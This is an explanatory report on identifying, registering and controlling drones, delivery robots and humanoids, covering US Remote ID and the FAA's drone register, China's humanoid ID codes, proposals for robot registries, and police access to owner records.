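# Identifying and controlling autonomous robots that enter public and private spaces

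## Robots in shared and private space

Drones, delivery robots, security and cleaning robots and humanoids now work in places that people share or own, such as the sky over a town, the pavement, the lobby of an office block and sometimes the home. Governments and property owners are deciding how to identify the owners of these machines, where the machines may go and who may stop them. Since December 2015, hobbyists in the United States have had to register with the federal government before flying any but the lightest drones. Rules for robots on the ground came later and still differ from place to place.

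A drone, or uncrewed aircraft system (UAS), is an aircraft with no pilot aboard, together with its controller and radio link. A delivery robot, which US statutes usually call a personal delivery device, is a small wheeled machine that carries goods on pavements. Security robots patrol a site with cameras and other sensors, and cleaning robots mostly wash floors. A humanoid has roughly the shape of a person, which in principle lets it use doors, stairs and tools designed for people. Software or a remote operator may steer any of these machines, and the two can alternate. For example, a delivery robot may follow most of its route alone but need an operator at a difficult crossing.

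### How many machines there are

The available counts measure different things (registrations, estimated fleets and yearly sales), so they can't meaningfully be added together. The fullest figures for drones come from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In the 2026 edition of its compendium on new kinds of aircraft, the FAA put the active commercial fleet of small drones, those under 55 pounds (25 kilograms), at 424,516 at the end of 2025, about 24,000 more than a year earlier. This is a direct count of register entries, because commercial operators must register each aircraft separately. Hobbyists register once and may fly several drones, so the FAA estimates their fleet. It multiplied about 323,000 registered hobbyists by about three drones each, based on a survey, and got 1.59 million in its text and 1.55 million in its table. Its lower and upper bounds are 0.41 million and 1.93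 million. The hobby fleet is shrinking, while the number of drones above 55 pounds reached 8,637 after 4,753 were added to the register in 2025.

Even counts of registered drones differ. FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) lists 453,635 commercial registrations in November 2025, about 29,000 more than the compendium lists for the end of December, and a month of ordinary expiries is far too small to explain the gap. Registers also omit drones whose owners never registered them, as Hardee and Torphy (2025) pointed out in testimony to a US Senate committee on behalf of the Justice Department and the FBI.

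The main source on ground robots is the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, which counts sales. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reprints an IFR release reporting that almost 250,000 professional service robots were sold worldwide in 2025, of which 117,500 moved goods. Few of those will encounter pedestrians, since the largest use in that group, according to the earlier IFR release *Service robots see global growth boom*, was transport inside buildings away from public traffic. That release also reports sales of more than 25,000 cleaning robots in 2024 and about 3,100 robots for security and rescue, three-quarters of them for security. All these numbers come from a sample of suppliers (238 in the 2026 edition). The IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry and advises against comparing one year's edition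 with another's. Consumers bought a further 34.2 million robots in 2025, mostly household machines.

Pavement robots are few by comparison, but they are concentrated in particular places. Kataria (2026), in *Serve Robotics’ revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million*, reports that one American operator had roughly 2,050 robots in 44 cities at the end of March 2026. At Ohio State University, 125 robots made nearly 235,000 deliveries to university buildings in the 2025–26 academic year, about 1,500 on a typical day (Axios, *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus*, 2026), so a robot at the entrance is routine for the people who look after those buildings.

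Counts vary most for humanoids. The IFR counts about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimetres) sold worldwide in 2025 for commercial and professional work. Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026) cites an industry report that puts Chinese shipments above 40,000 in the first half of 2026, or 97% of the world total. Growth may account for part of the difference, but the Chinese figure comes without a definition and may well include smaller machines and those for research and entertainment, which the IFR left out. The IFR also notes that humanoids in current use often need a remote operator, so a humanoid in a lobby may be controlled by someone whom nobody in the building can see.

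### Four questions at the door

When a delivery robot stops at the door of an office building, the guard needs to find out which robot it is, who is responsible for it, whether it is allowed to be there, and whether anyone can stop it if it isn't.

Identification is how a machine, or a mark on it, indicates which machine it is. A robot could have a number on its side, a code that a guard scans, or a radio signal. Drones in the United States use Remote ID, a radio message that gives the drone's identity, its position and the position of its operator or take-off point. Anyone can copy a number on a robot's side, so the number alone doesn't prove which robot it is. Authentication is a check that an announced identity is true. The guard could call the delivery company and ask whether its robot 41 is at the door now. Or the building's entry system could send the robot a challenge that only the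 real robot 41 can answer, because no other machine holds the right secret key.

Even a genuine ID number is of little use unless it is registered, meaning that a database entry ties it to a machine or its owner. With that entry, the guard, or more likely the police, could trace "41" to a company with an address. China has begun to apply registration to humanoids through a system of robot codes. Finding the responsible party can still take some work. Axios reports that on many American campuses, students order through a platform such as Grubhub, a robot company carries the food, and the university or its contractor runs the kitchens. If the robot blocks a fire exit, the guard needs to reach the robot company, but the receipt probably names the platform.

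Authorisation is permission for a given machine to be in a given place at a given time. For example, a landlord may allow delivery robots into the lobby between eleven and two if a tenant has placed an order. A robot that is registered, correctly marked and authenticated would still not be authorised to be there at three in the morning. Authorisation also does not establish that the cargo is safe or that whoever is steering can be trusted.

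The guard can stop the robot by leaving the door locked, because the robot is slow and the building has walls. A drone above the roof is faster and isn't blocked by the walls, and without detection equipment the guard may not know it has arrived.

Officials have not always been able to identify drones quickly. In late 2024, the FBI received more than 5,000 tips about reported drone sightings in New Jersey. According to *2024*, an opinion piece in the trade publication Commercial UAV News, the tips produced about 100 leads, and federal officials concluded that people had seen lawful drones, crewed aircraft, helicopters and stars. Officials could not promptly tell residents what each light was or whether it had permission to fly. A worse failure followed in February 2026 at Fort Hancock, Texas, where a military laser shot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone. The military and the agency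 had not coordinated their operations, so the laser's operators mistook the drone for a threat.

### Who controls which space

Aviation authorities regulate airspace. In the United States, the FAA decides who may fly near airports and can close airspace for an event. During the 2026 football World Cup, it banned unauthorised flights within three nautical miles of match venues, up to an altitude of 3,000 feet. Cities regulate pavements, usually through permits and traffic rules, although some US state laws limit what a city may forbid. Owners control their land and buildings and may turn a robot away as they would a courier.

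At an office block, the landlord sets the rules for the lobby, the city for the pavement outside, and the FAA for flights overhead. How far the landlord's rights reach into the air just above the roof is legally disputed. A single delivery can cross all of these boundaries within a minute. Universities face a simpler situation because they typically own the paths as well as the buildings and can cover both in one contract. This may be part of the reason delivery robots became established on campuses early.

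Controlling a space does not give someone the authority to use force on the machines in it. A landlord who shoots down a drone may break the federal law against destroying aircraft. Congress has authorized only certain federal agencies and, more recently, state and local officers with federal certification to disable drones (Congressional Research Service, *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions*, 2026).

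### Five kinds of unwelcome machine

A guard's checks work differently depending on who or what is behind the machine, and five kinds are worth keeping apart.

Careless owners mean no harm, but they lose track of their machines or do not know the rules, and the damage can still be serious. During the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles in 2025, a privately owned drone hit a firefighting aircraft and put it out of service. Commercial UAV News does not suggest that the owner intended the collision.

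An operator may knowingly break the law with a correctly identified robot. For example, a registered drone might film through bedroom windows while broadcasting a correct Remote ID message. Identification works in such cases, and enforcing the law is up to the police and the courts.

A hijacked robot is lawful and correctly identified, but someone other than its operator has taken control of it. This is the hardest case for the guard at the office block, because robot 41's identity and delivery are both genuine.

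An anonymous machine either has no identification or has identification that cannot be traced to anyone. Hardee and Torphy describe a Pennsylvania man who used an unregistered drone to drop explosive devices to terrorise a former girlfriend. He received a five-year prison sentence in 2020.

No one is directing a software-run machine while it operates. Someone may have launched it an hour ago and gone home, or its owner may not know where it is. Much of the police response to drones consists of finding the pilot. Hardee and Torphy explain that detection equipment can use a drone's radio signals to locate its operator, whom officers then deal with by ordinary means. This method doesn't work when the drone has no operator.

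These kinds overlap, and a software-run drone may also be anonymous. They do not correspond exactly to the common division into cooperative machines, which identify themselves as the rules require, and non-cooperative ones, which do not. A hijacked robot can still identify itself as required, and a robot whose hobbyist owner forgot to register it is non-cooperative but mostly harmless.

### The record of misuse

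Official figures on robot misuse concern drones, and the longest series comes from prisons. The US Bureau of Prisons logged 23 drone incursions and sightings in 2018 and 479 in 2024, according to Hardee and Torphy. Part of that rise must come from better counting, since the bureau adopted its reporting policy only in 2018 and fitted detection systems at 64 of its 121 facilities between 2021 and 2024. Corrections1, a news site for prison staff, reported that staff at the federal prison at Fort Dix in New Jersey had intercepted a drone drop with a 46-pound laundry bag full of contraband. ABC News (2025) reported 71 drone incidents at Georgia's state prisons in one month, the state's highest monthly figure. In an earlier Georgia case, officials used the location history from a captured drone to find that it had visited prisons across the state, and the investigation led to more than 150 arrests,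 including those of prison staff.

Smugglers on the US-Mexico border fly drones to watch the officers looking for them. Wilson (2025) testified to the US Senate that the Texas Department of Public Safety's own sensors detected 1,216 drone incursions between April 2024 and April 2025, and called this a fraction of the true number.

Figures for airports are less reliable. The FAA recorded 1,860 drone sightings in a year, according to Autonomy Global's *Certified Isn't the Same as Competent*, but a reported sighting doesn't confirm that a drone was there. In April 2026 the crew of a United Airlines flight approaching San Diego reported hitting a drone at 3,000 feet, and neither the airline nor the FAA found physical evidence of a collision. After the New Jersey sightings, it would be rash to assume that every such report involved a drone.

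Data on drones over crowds are better, because the FBI brings its own detection equipment. Hardee and Torphy report that the bureau detected 1,210 drones flying unlawfully during 73 protection operations at events such as the Super Bowl. It located the operator in 377 cases (31%) and tried to stop 173 drones by technical means. More than 240,000 events could have qualified for the same protection over the period, so the total number of unlawful flights over crowds is unknown and probably much larger. Deliberate attacks are rare in this record, and most ended at the planning stage. In November 2024, prosecutors charged a Tennessee man with plotting to fly explosives into an energy facility, and a court convicted another Tennessee man of conspiring to murder federal employees, partly with drones carrying incendiary devices. In one spying case, a Chinese national used a drone to photograph a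 naval shipyard in Virginia in January 2024.

These figures don't separate flights controlled by a person from flights controlled by software, so they don't show how many of the drones were autonomous. Nearly all the court cases involve a human operator. In one, security staff at a California space base walked up to the man flying the drone, who hid it in his jacket. But prosecutions are a biased sample, because police bring charges when they find somebody, and a drone with nobody at the controls is less likely to lead them to a defendant. Most of the operators the FBI did not locate, who flew 833 drones at crowded events, were probably nearby, but some may have programmed a route and left. None of the cases that Hardee and Torphy describe in their account of the threat involves hijacking.

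Hardee and Torphy, Wilson and the Congressional Research Service all cover aircraft rather than ground robots, so their figures do not measure any crimes that people may have committed with delivery robots, patrol robots or humanoids.

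## Registration and who answers for a machine

A registry entry usually holds a name, an address and contact details, and often the robot's model and the manufacturer's serial number. Registries differ in who writes the entries and who may read them, which determines what a guard or police officer can learn from the number on a robot.

If police look up robot 41 and find a delivery company's name, they learn only that someone gave this name when registering the number. The robot at the door may be a different one with the same number painted on it, or the company may have sold the robot, rented it out or lost control of it to a hijacker. The name is still useful because police can ask the company what became of its robot, and a company that would otherwise be blamed has good reason to answer.

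### Drone registration in the United States

In the US, people who fly drones only for fun must register if their drone weighs more than 250 grams (0.55 pounds). They pay five dollars for a number that lasts three years and put it on every drone they own. Anyone who flies for work must register even a lighter drone. Drones of 55 pounds or more go into the older register for crewed aircraft.

The 250-gram limit comes from an estimate of the risk that a falling drone kills someone. In 2015 a task force convened by the FAA assumed that an object striking a person's head with 80 joules of energy has about a 30% chance of killing them. A 250-gram drone falls at about 25 metres per second at most, which gives it roughly that energy (½ × 0.25 × 25² ≈ 78 joules). The calculation did not include cameras, so the register leaves out many of the light camera drones that hobbyists fly, although a neighbour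 may worry more about being filmed than about being hit.

Hobbyists challenged the rule, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court struck it down for recreational flyers because Congress had earlier forbidden the FAA to make new rules for model aircraft. Congress restored the registration requirement that December.

Since 2019, owners have had to put the registration number on the outside of the drone. Before that, they could write it inside the battery compartment, and security agencies feared that an officer opening the compartment might set off a hidden explosive. The number only has to be legible up close, so nobody on the ground can read it while the drone is flying, which is one reason for Remote ID.

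The FAA does not publish the names and addresses of small-drone owners, though police can obtain them. A resident who finds a crashed drone in the garden can read its registration number but can't find out whose it is without official help. Anyone can search the register of crewed aircraft by tail number, although since 2025 private owners have been able to ask the FAA to withhold their details.

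Drone registration mostly helps police find people who were willing to register. It can lead them to a careless owner whose drone came down on a motorway, or to a registered owner who knowingly broke the law. Smugglers have no reason to register, and the Pennsylvania man who dropped explosives had not registered either. However, if police do find the owner of an unregistered drone, they can charge the owner with failing to register it.

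### China's code for humanoid robots

The American registry starts from the owner. China's scheme for humanoids, launched in Beijing on 22 May 2026, starts from the factory. Each robot gets a 29-character code that is meant to stay with it until a recycler takes it apart. Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) gives the layout:

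| Characters | Length | What they identify |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2 | Country |
| 3–6 | 4 | Company that made the robot |
| 7–12 | 6 | Product model |
| 13–29 | 17 | Individual robot |

The code is more accurately described as 29 characters than as 29 digits, the term some reports use, because the country code follows a national standard of two-character abbreviations. The long final part is partly a compromise, since the layout lets companies fit their existing numbers into the new code. As 陈 (2026) reported in the Global Times article *2.8万台机器人有“身份证号”了*, the leading manufacturers already had their own numbering systems. Dong Jian, of the institute that helped to draft the standard, said that compatibility and agreement had been harder than the technology.

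A standards committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) led the work on the platform that holds the codes. A ministry official, Xie Shaofeng, chairs the committee. The deputy chairs include Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of AgiBot, according to MIIT's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026). The research firm Smart Analytics Global estimates that those two companies shipped about three-quarters of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Standards bodies often give seats to manufacturers, and this probably helped the scheme spread quickly, but it also means that the largest makers help write the rules they will have to follow.

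The specification covers the robot's whole life. A maker has to assign the code before the robot leaves the factory, and every humanoid sold or used in China needs an entry on the platform. If robots share a defect, the maker has to recall them and update their entries. 周 (2026), in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that a service company needs authorisation to replace a key part, and must then relink the code to the robot and retest it. When a robot is worn out, the recycler wipes its data and removes its links to other records, and nobody may refurbish and sell the scrapped robot.

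The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* describes a live record of joint wear, battery condition and the training history of the robot's AI. Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots* gives a similar list, taken from a LinkedIn article. The official accounts mention a technical file of the robot's main parameters and entries for each stage of its life, but no live data, so the claim that the platform already collects such data remains unconfirmed. Xie complained that without a trustworthy real-time record it is hard to tell, after an accident, whether the user made a mistake or the product was defective, so the committee may eventually want live data.

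Under the scheme, a guard could scan a humanoid's code with a phone and see its manufacturer, model and production date, according to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026). These details don't identify the person who sent the robot, so the code is more like the chassis number a factory stamps on a car than the number plate, which can be traced to the car's current keeper. The manufacturer could help the guard only if it knew who had bought the robot.

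### Is the code compulsory?

Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) describes a rule of "no code, no market access", which is part of a group standard, a type of document that Chinese industry bodies issue and companies adopt by choice. Guangming Daily reported in June that only group standards existed so far and that officials were drafting mandatory ones, so the law does not yet require every company to use the code. More than 30 leading companies had signed agreements to join the system, as had cities including Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and Ningbo. The official reports mention no penalty for selling a robot without a code.

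To change this, the ministry published draft measures on 5 November 2026 that would require a code on robots of every kind, including industrial and service robots. It invited comments until 5 December. The fullest account is *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026), from the financial portal 中财网. Before a robot leaves the factory, its maker would mark it in at least three forms: digital, human-readable and machine-readable. All three would have to match, so an inspector could detect a repainted number by comparing it with the other two.

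Makers would then have 20 working days to file the code, so a look-up could fail for a genuine new robot. They could not normally request more codes in a year than three times their previous year's output, and the platform would cancel any codes still unfiled at the end of the following January. These limits are presumably meant to keep spare codes from piling up, since a counterfeiter could use a valid code that has no robot attached. For robots already sold, makers would file their own serial numbers.

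The draft relies on a voluntary national standard. Such a standard becomes binding in practice once a government regulation cites it, according to IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* (2026). The new code has four parts (maker, product description, sequence number and "other"). It is not yet clear whether the 29-character codes will carry over.

Separate ethics guidelines that China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued on 30 November call for visible markers showing that a machine is an intelligent robot, and tell developers not to conceal its non-human nature, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). Such a marker is easy to confuse with a code, but while it would help someone who mistook a humanoid for a person in a dark car park, it would not help them find the owner.

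### What the figure of 28,000 counts

Reports of the launch agree on a figure of 28,000 robots but not on what it measures. Trock (2026), in *China Has So Many Humanoid Robots*, writes of tens of thousands of humanoids "in operation", and humanoid.guide's *China rolls out 29 digit humanoid robot IDs for tracking*, which relies on that article, gives about 28,000 as the number operating. The official accounts contradict this. Xinhua, Guangming Daily and Chen's report, which drew on the standards committee itself, all give 28,000 as the number of robots with codes, across more than 200 models from over 100 companies. A robot with a code may be standing in a warehouse or a laboratory, and the official accounts do not give the number at work in China.

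The share of the industry that the scheme covers depends on how many humanoids China has made, and estimates vary widely. The industry report's count of Chinese shipments in the first half of 2026, which 廖 (2026) also cites in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, agrees with the government's figures. In C114通信网's *工信部：我国人形机器人今年产量或将超过10万台* (2026), a vice-minister puts output at about 20,000 in 2025 and above 40,000 in the following six months. That makes about 60,000 robots in eighteen months, so 28,000 codes would cover a little under half of them.

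Market researchers count far fewer. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* reports two estimates of worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026: 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research. If Chinese companies made 97% of the lower figure, and shipped the 14,400 in 2025 that Liao's article cites from another report, their total since the start of 2025 is about 33,000, and the codes would cover roughly 85% of it. Both percentages are probably too low, because the count of codes dates from late May and the shipments run to the end of June. The scheme may have reached anywhere from about half to nearly all of recent Chinese humanoids, depending mostly on what each source counts as a humanoid.

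### The case for robot number plates

In October 2020, Andra Keay, who leads the US industry association Silicon Valley Robotics, proposed a registry and "license plates" for robots in public spaces, well before China began issuing codes. She drew on principles that a British research council had developed in 2010. Robohub's *Why we need a robot registry* (2020) states her aim: "It should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot."

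*The Reason National Robot Registries Are Becoming Essential* (Low, 2020) reposts a column from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in which Stacey Higginbotham proposed national robot registries. Her example was Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot that weighs 32.5 kilograms, opens doors and was then on sale to companies for $74,500. She argued that someone who met one in a car park would want to know why it was there and whom to call if it malfunctioned. Under her proposal, companies would list each public robot's make, model and purpose, along with a contact, in a national database. She pointed out that the FAA already had a registry for drones.

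The argument for registration depends on a passer-by being able to read a number on the robot, look it up, and find an entry that leads to someone who can answer for the robot. If any of these steps fails, registration doesn't help a person who meets a robot in a car park.

A registration number is easier to read on a ground robot than on a flying one. A delivery robot moves at about walking pace and often stops, so large characters on its side would be enough. The scheme still needs some form of authentication to guard against copied numbers.

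Public look-up is the hardest part to defend, and the comparison with number plates doesn't support it. A 1994 US federal law restricts who may obtain a driver's personal details from vehicle records, so a stranger can't simply turn a plate into a name. The FAA similarly withholds drone owners' details. Higginbotham's version mostly avoids the problem because it covers companies, which lose little when the public learns their phone number. The problem becomes serious once households own humanoids, because an open registry would let anyone who saw a robot on the street find the address where an expensive machine is kept.

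Higginbotham also compared her marker to a pet's microchip, which is the better model for private owners. Someone who finds a lost dog typically takes it to a vet, who scans the chip so that the registry can contact the owner. A robot registry could likewise pass messages to owners and give their names only to the police. The drawback is delay, which matters little when a robot is stuck on a kerb but a great deal when it is pushing at a door.

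She also considered requiring robots to report their live location, in addition to having a static registry entry. Kiwibot's delivery robots were already reporting their positions to San José's transport department, and cities now write similar requirements into permits. Higginbotham thought that live location made sense for robots that travel the streets but was probably overkill for machines that only clean floors or patrol car parks. Keay suggested that robots at risk of hacking might have to report their movements even if they normally stay indoors. A position report could show that such a robot had left its warehouse, which a registry entry alone could not.

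### Second-hand, home-built and rented robots

The proposals rarely address what happens when the responsible party changes or was never a company. The most common case is a used robot. A commercial drone's US registration does not pass to the buyer, who has to register the aircraft again. If the buyer doesn't, police who trace the old number will reach the seller, who can at least tell them who bought it. Some car registries hold the seller responsible until the seller reports the sale, and a robot registry could easily copy that rule. The Chinese code identifies the robot, so it stays the same however often the robot is sold, but it still leads to the maker. The published rules on resale concern scrapped machines, and a working robot sold privately could end up with an otherwise accurate entry that doesn't show who has it.

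A home-built robot has no manufacturer to give it a number. The American drone rules work well for such machines because hobbyists register themselves and put their own number on whatever they build. Schemes based on factory codes are poorly suited to them. The Chinese format reserves four characters for a company, and the November draft places its duties on manufacturers. Higginbotham's database would also omit amateurs' robots, because only companies would have to report. A registry meant to cover machines in public spaces therefore needs to let owners make entries, whatever the manufacturer has already done.

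The registered owner of a rented robot is easy to find but does not control it. Car hire has a workable solution, in which the number plate identifies the hire company and the company's contract shows who had the car that day. A robot registry wouldn't need to hold the renter's name as long as the law required the owner to keep the contract. Keay proposes a database of "owners/operators", but with a rented robot these are different people. A security guard needs the operator, who can call the robot back, while someone the robot has injured may need the owner, who is more likely to have insurance. An entry with contact details for both would help in either case.

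### When software directs the machine

Suppose a tenant asks a software agent, a program that chooses its own steps towards a goal, to get a parcel across town. If the agent books a robot from a delivery company, little changes for the guard. The robot's number leads to the company that operates it, and the company's booking record leads to the tenant.

Responsibility is harder to assign if the tenant owns a humanoid and the agent steers it directly. The tenant set the goal but did not decide to send the robot through the fire exit. One company supplied the agent, another built the robot, and a fault in either product could explain what happened. Under the principles that Keay adopted, humans, not robots, are the responsible agents. This rules out blaming the machine but leaves open which human is responsible. The Next Web similarly argues that the Chinese code does not settle who is responsible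 for what a robot does.

One answer is to make the registered owner liable first and let the owner recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured person can then make a claim without investigating the software, and owners have a reason to insure and supervise their robots. But owners cannot inspect or correct the agent's decisions, and suppliers that rarely face claims have less reason to improve their products. The rule works tolerably if owners can prove what the software did, which requires records of which agent was in control, what instructions it had and when. Liability also does not stop a robot during an incident. If the owner launched it and went to bed, a guard who calls the registered number may reach only voicemail, so the registered contact should be someone who can halt the machine at any hour.

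Researchers have separately proposed identities for AI agents, mostly for software that acts online. *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, so that people dealing with it could learn about it and know whom to contact if it malfunctions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes digital credentials that show which person an agent acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. An agent steering a humanoid could carry either kind of identity, but neither proposal includes marking or registering the robot's body, so a guard looking at the robot would have no way to read that identity.

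The robot codes have the opposite gap, because they stay the same when the software changes. One humanoid could run a cleaning program in the morning and a tenant's agent in the afternoon. Even if China's platform logs the training history of a robot's AI, that would describe the software and not the person who gave the instructions. To find that person after an accident, an investigator would need a record linking the robot's code to the identity of the agent running it at the time.

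## How Remote ID works

A drone repeats its Remote ID message throughout a flight. People nearby can receive it on a phone, and the police can use the number in it to find the owner. The FAA compares the system to a number plate, but Remote ID also shows where the operator is.

### One flight

Suppose an estate agent hires a photographer to film the roof of the office block with a drone that has built-in Remote ID. The photographer has already registered the drone's serial number with the FAA, along with a name and address. Like China's humanoid codes, the serial number is assigned by the manufacturer and includes a manufacturer code.

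When the photographer switches the drone on, it tests its own transmitter, and it won't take off unless the transmitter works. From take-off to shutdown it sends a message at least once a second. FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), the rule that created the system, lists the contents:

- an identifier, either the drone's serial number or a session ID (a random code that changes with each flight)
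- the drone's latitude, longitude, altitude and velocity
- the latitude, longitude and altitude of the control station, here the controller in the photographer's hands
- the time
- whether the drone is in an emergency

The drone uses satellite signals to work out its altitude above a mathematical model of the Earth, not above the street. If the controller is at street level, subtracting its altitude from the drone's gives the drone's height above the street. The controller's altitude also helps locate an operator who is standing on a roof or balcony. The map positions of the drone and the controller must both be within 100 feet (30 metres) of the truth 95% of the time, which is close enough to send an officer to the right car park but perhaps not to the right car.

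The message normally travels over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so the drone needs no phone signal or internet connection. The format is public, so companies can build receivers for the police and phone apps for everyone else. A guard with such an app could see that a drone is above the roof and its operator is on the pavement across the road.

The guard would not see a name, because only the FAA can match the identifier to a registered owner, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *A Bright End to a Bleak Year* (2020). The guard hardly needs the name here, since the photographer is close enough to ask. The look-up matters more when the operator has left, or when an officer wants to know whether the flight has permission before sending anyone. Session IDs would stop strangers from using the number to follow one drone from flight to flight, but they were still a future option in June 2024, according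 to *Drones* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office.

### Who has to transmit

An American operator can comply in three ways. The usual one, which the photographer used, is to fly a drone whose maker has built in the transmitter and declared to the FAA that it meets the standard.

An older or home-built drone can carry an add-on module instead. The module sends its own serial number, so the message doesn't identify the aircraft. The message also gives the take-off point rather than the controller's position, and leaves out the emergency status. The person flying must be able to see the drone at all times, but an operator who has walked half a mile since take-off will not be at the location the message gives.

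The remaining way to comply is to fly without a transmitter at an FAA-approved site, such as a model-aircraft club's field. Only recognised community organisations and educational institutions can apply for a site, and the operator must stay there and keep the drone in sight. An officer who sees a drone that isn't broadcasting over such a field can ask the club whose it is.

Drones that must be registered must also transmit Remote ID, including police drones unless the FAA agrees otherwise. Military drones are exempt. Flights entirely indoors are also exempt, because the FAA regulates only the navigable airspace outside. The rule applies only to aircraft, so it does not require a delivery robot on the pavement to transmit anything.

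Crewed aircraft already have a system called ADS-B for announcing their positions, but the FAA barred most drones from using it. The agency feared that so many drones transmitting would overload the frequencies and that ground receivers could fail to detect crewed aircraft.

The FAA published the rule on 15 January 2021. Makers had until 16 September 2022 to build compliant drones, and operators had to comply from 16 September 2023. Just before that date, the FAA acknowledged that many operators would find it "difficult or impossible" to comply in time, and said it might overlook violations until 16 March 2024. The rule has been fully enforceable since then.

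### Why the FAA dropped internet reporting

The FAA's first proposal, in December 2019, would have had drones report over the internet as well as by radio. The controller, often a phone, would have sent the flight's details to a private company called a Remote ID service supplier, which would have kept them for six months and passed them on as appropriate. A major advantage was that phone masts already existed, so nobody would have had to install receivers to listen for drones. The FAA expected suppliers to do this for free and profit from selling other services, an arrangement it already used for approving flights near airports.

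The FAA received about 53,000 comments on the proposal, many of which opposed the internet requirement. Rural operators pointed out that some of the safest places to fly have no phone coverage. Emergency officials worried that a cyberattack on the suppliers could ground drones across the country, including fire service drones. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency warned that drones built to European rules might not comply, since those rules made internet reporting optional. Operators also objected to the cost of data plans and the loss of privacy. When the FAA brought prospective suppliers together in early 2020, they said it was difficult to write technical specifications for drones that nobody had designed yet.

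The mobile industry, including AT&T and Qualcomm, supported sending Remote ID over phone networks, arguing that the networks offered encryption and could check that a device was genuine. These companies stood to gain from the extra traffic, but the argument is sound, and broadcast Remote ID has no such check. Some police agencies said broadcast would be enough for the time being. The FAA adopted broadcast alone, and rejected a compromise that would have let each operator choose between the two methods, because it wanted anyone near a drone to be able to identify it.

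With broadcast, the authorities see a drone only while it is flying within range of a receiver. An officer who reaches the office block ten minutes after the drone has landed learns nothing from Remote ID unless a receiver there kept a log. With internet reporting, an official in Washington could have called up every connected drone over New Jersey during the sightings of late 2024, and the suppliers' records would have shown where each had flown the week before. Broadcast, however, works without a phone signal and creates no central record of everyone's flights. Neither design would show a drone whose owner did not take part.

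### What the auditors found in 2024

A broadcast system needs people on the ground who know how to use it. GAO examined whether the police knew how in an audit that ran from July 2022 to June 2024. It reviewed federal plans and interviewed officials and 23 outside groups: five local police forces, including New York's and Houston's, one tribal nation, one state aviation department, and 16 others, including drone companies, trade associations and groups representing cities and state legislatures. GAO chose the groups for their work on FAA committees or because others in the field recommended them, and cautioned that their answers do not represent any wider population.

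The tribal, state and local agencies knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation, and said the FAA had sent them nothing on the subject. This is partly unsurprising, because operators did not yet have to transmit for much of the audit. But the sample came partly from FAA committees, so these agencies probably knew more than the average small-town police force, and agencies nationwide may well have known even less in 2024.

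Officers who did pick up a drone's number had to send it to one of the FAA's law enforcement liaison agents, who checked the register and replied with the owner's details. In January 2024, 25 of these agents served the whole country, which has roughly 18,000 police agencies, and they also worked on drug smuggling by air. They typically answered within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said that relying on these agents would significantly delay a response. Police could use an answer two days later to visit an owner about a past flight, but not to decide what to do about a drone over a stadium.

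The delay was partly legal. Until September 2023, the FAA's published privacy notice allowed it to share owners' details with police only in connection with the FAA's own enforcement. The FAA then widened the notice to cover investigations by other agencies and began work on a direct electronic connection to the register. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was meanwhile planning an app for officers to access the register. The two agencies had no timetable for working together, and the FAA could not start testing its connection because the app did not exist yet. DHS also told GAO that the app would not deliver its full benefits without a large network of Remote ID receivers, which was still in early planning.

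Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool* reported that local police still had no access to the database at the time of the New Jersey sightings, nearly a year after the FAA began enforcing Remote ID.

### The DiSCVR look-up tool

The FAA's DiSCVR tool, short for Drone Information for Safety, Compliance, Verification and Reporting, connects officers to the agency's records. An officer enters a serial number from a Remote ID message or a registration number from a drone's casing, and the tool searches for a match. It can return the owner's name, phone number and address, along with any permission to fly in controlled airspace.

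According to the FAA's description, the tool does not receive Remote ID signals or track drones, so somebody must first get a number from the drone. An officer without one can search by place and date, but that search shows only who had approval to fly there, not who is flying. A missing record doesn't prove an offence, since some drones need neither registration nor permission.

In January 2026, the FAA gave GAO documents showing that the tool existed and that DHS had agreed to use it, and GAO marked its recommendation on the connection as implemented. It did the same for its recommendation on police guidance after the FAA demonstrated a look-up application at a public safety conference in March. GAO did not measure how many officers use the tool or how quickly they get answers. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part and has no direct access to the FAA's drone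 data. FBI teams that look for drones at major events presumably have to get owners' names through another agency. GAO's recommendation on the DHS app remains open. DHS had aimed to finish by August 2025, and GAO asked for an update in January 2026 but was still waiting for one.

Most evidence of use comes from the trade press. Zoldi's *DiSCVR*, an article based on a 2026 public safety drone conference, reports that the Transportation Security Administration, which protects airports, had made about 10,000 queries. Checks that once took the agency hours or days of calls and emails now took minutes to hours. In one case, campus police looked up a drone over their university, phoned the operator at home and confirmed that he had permission for a mapping flight, without sending anyone to see him. These accounts are encouraging, but they come from people involved in the project, and the number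 of queries does not show how many found an owner.

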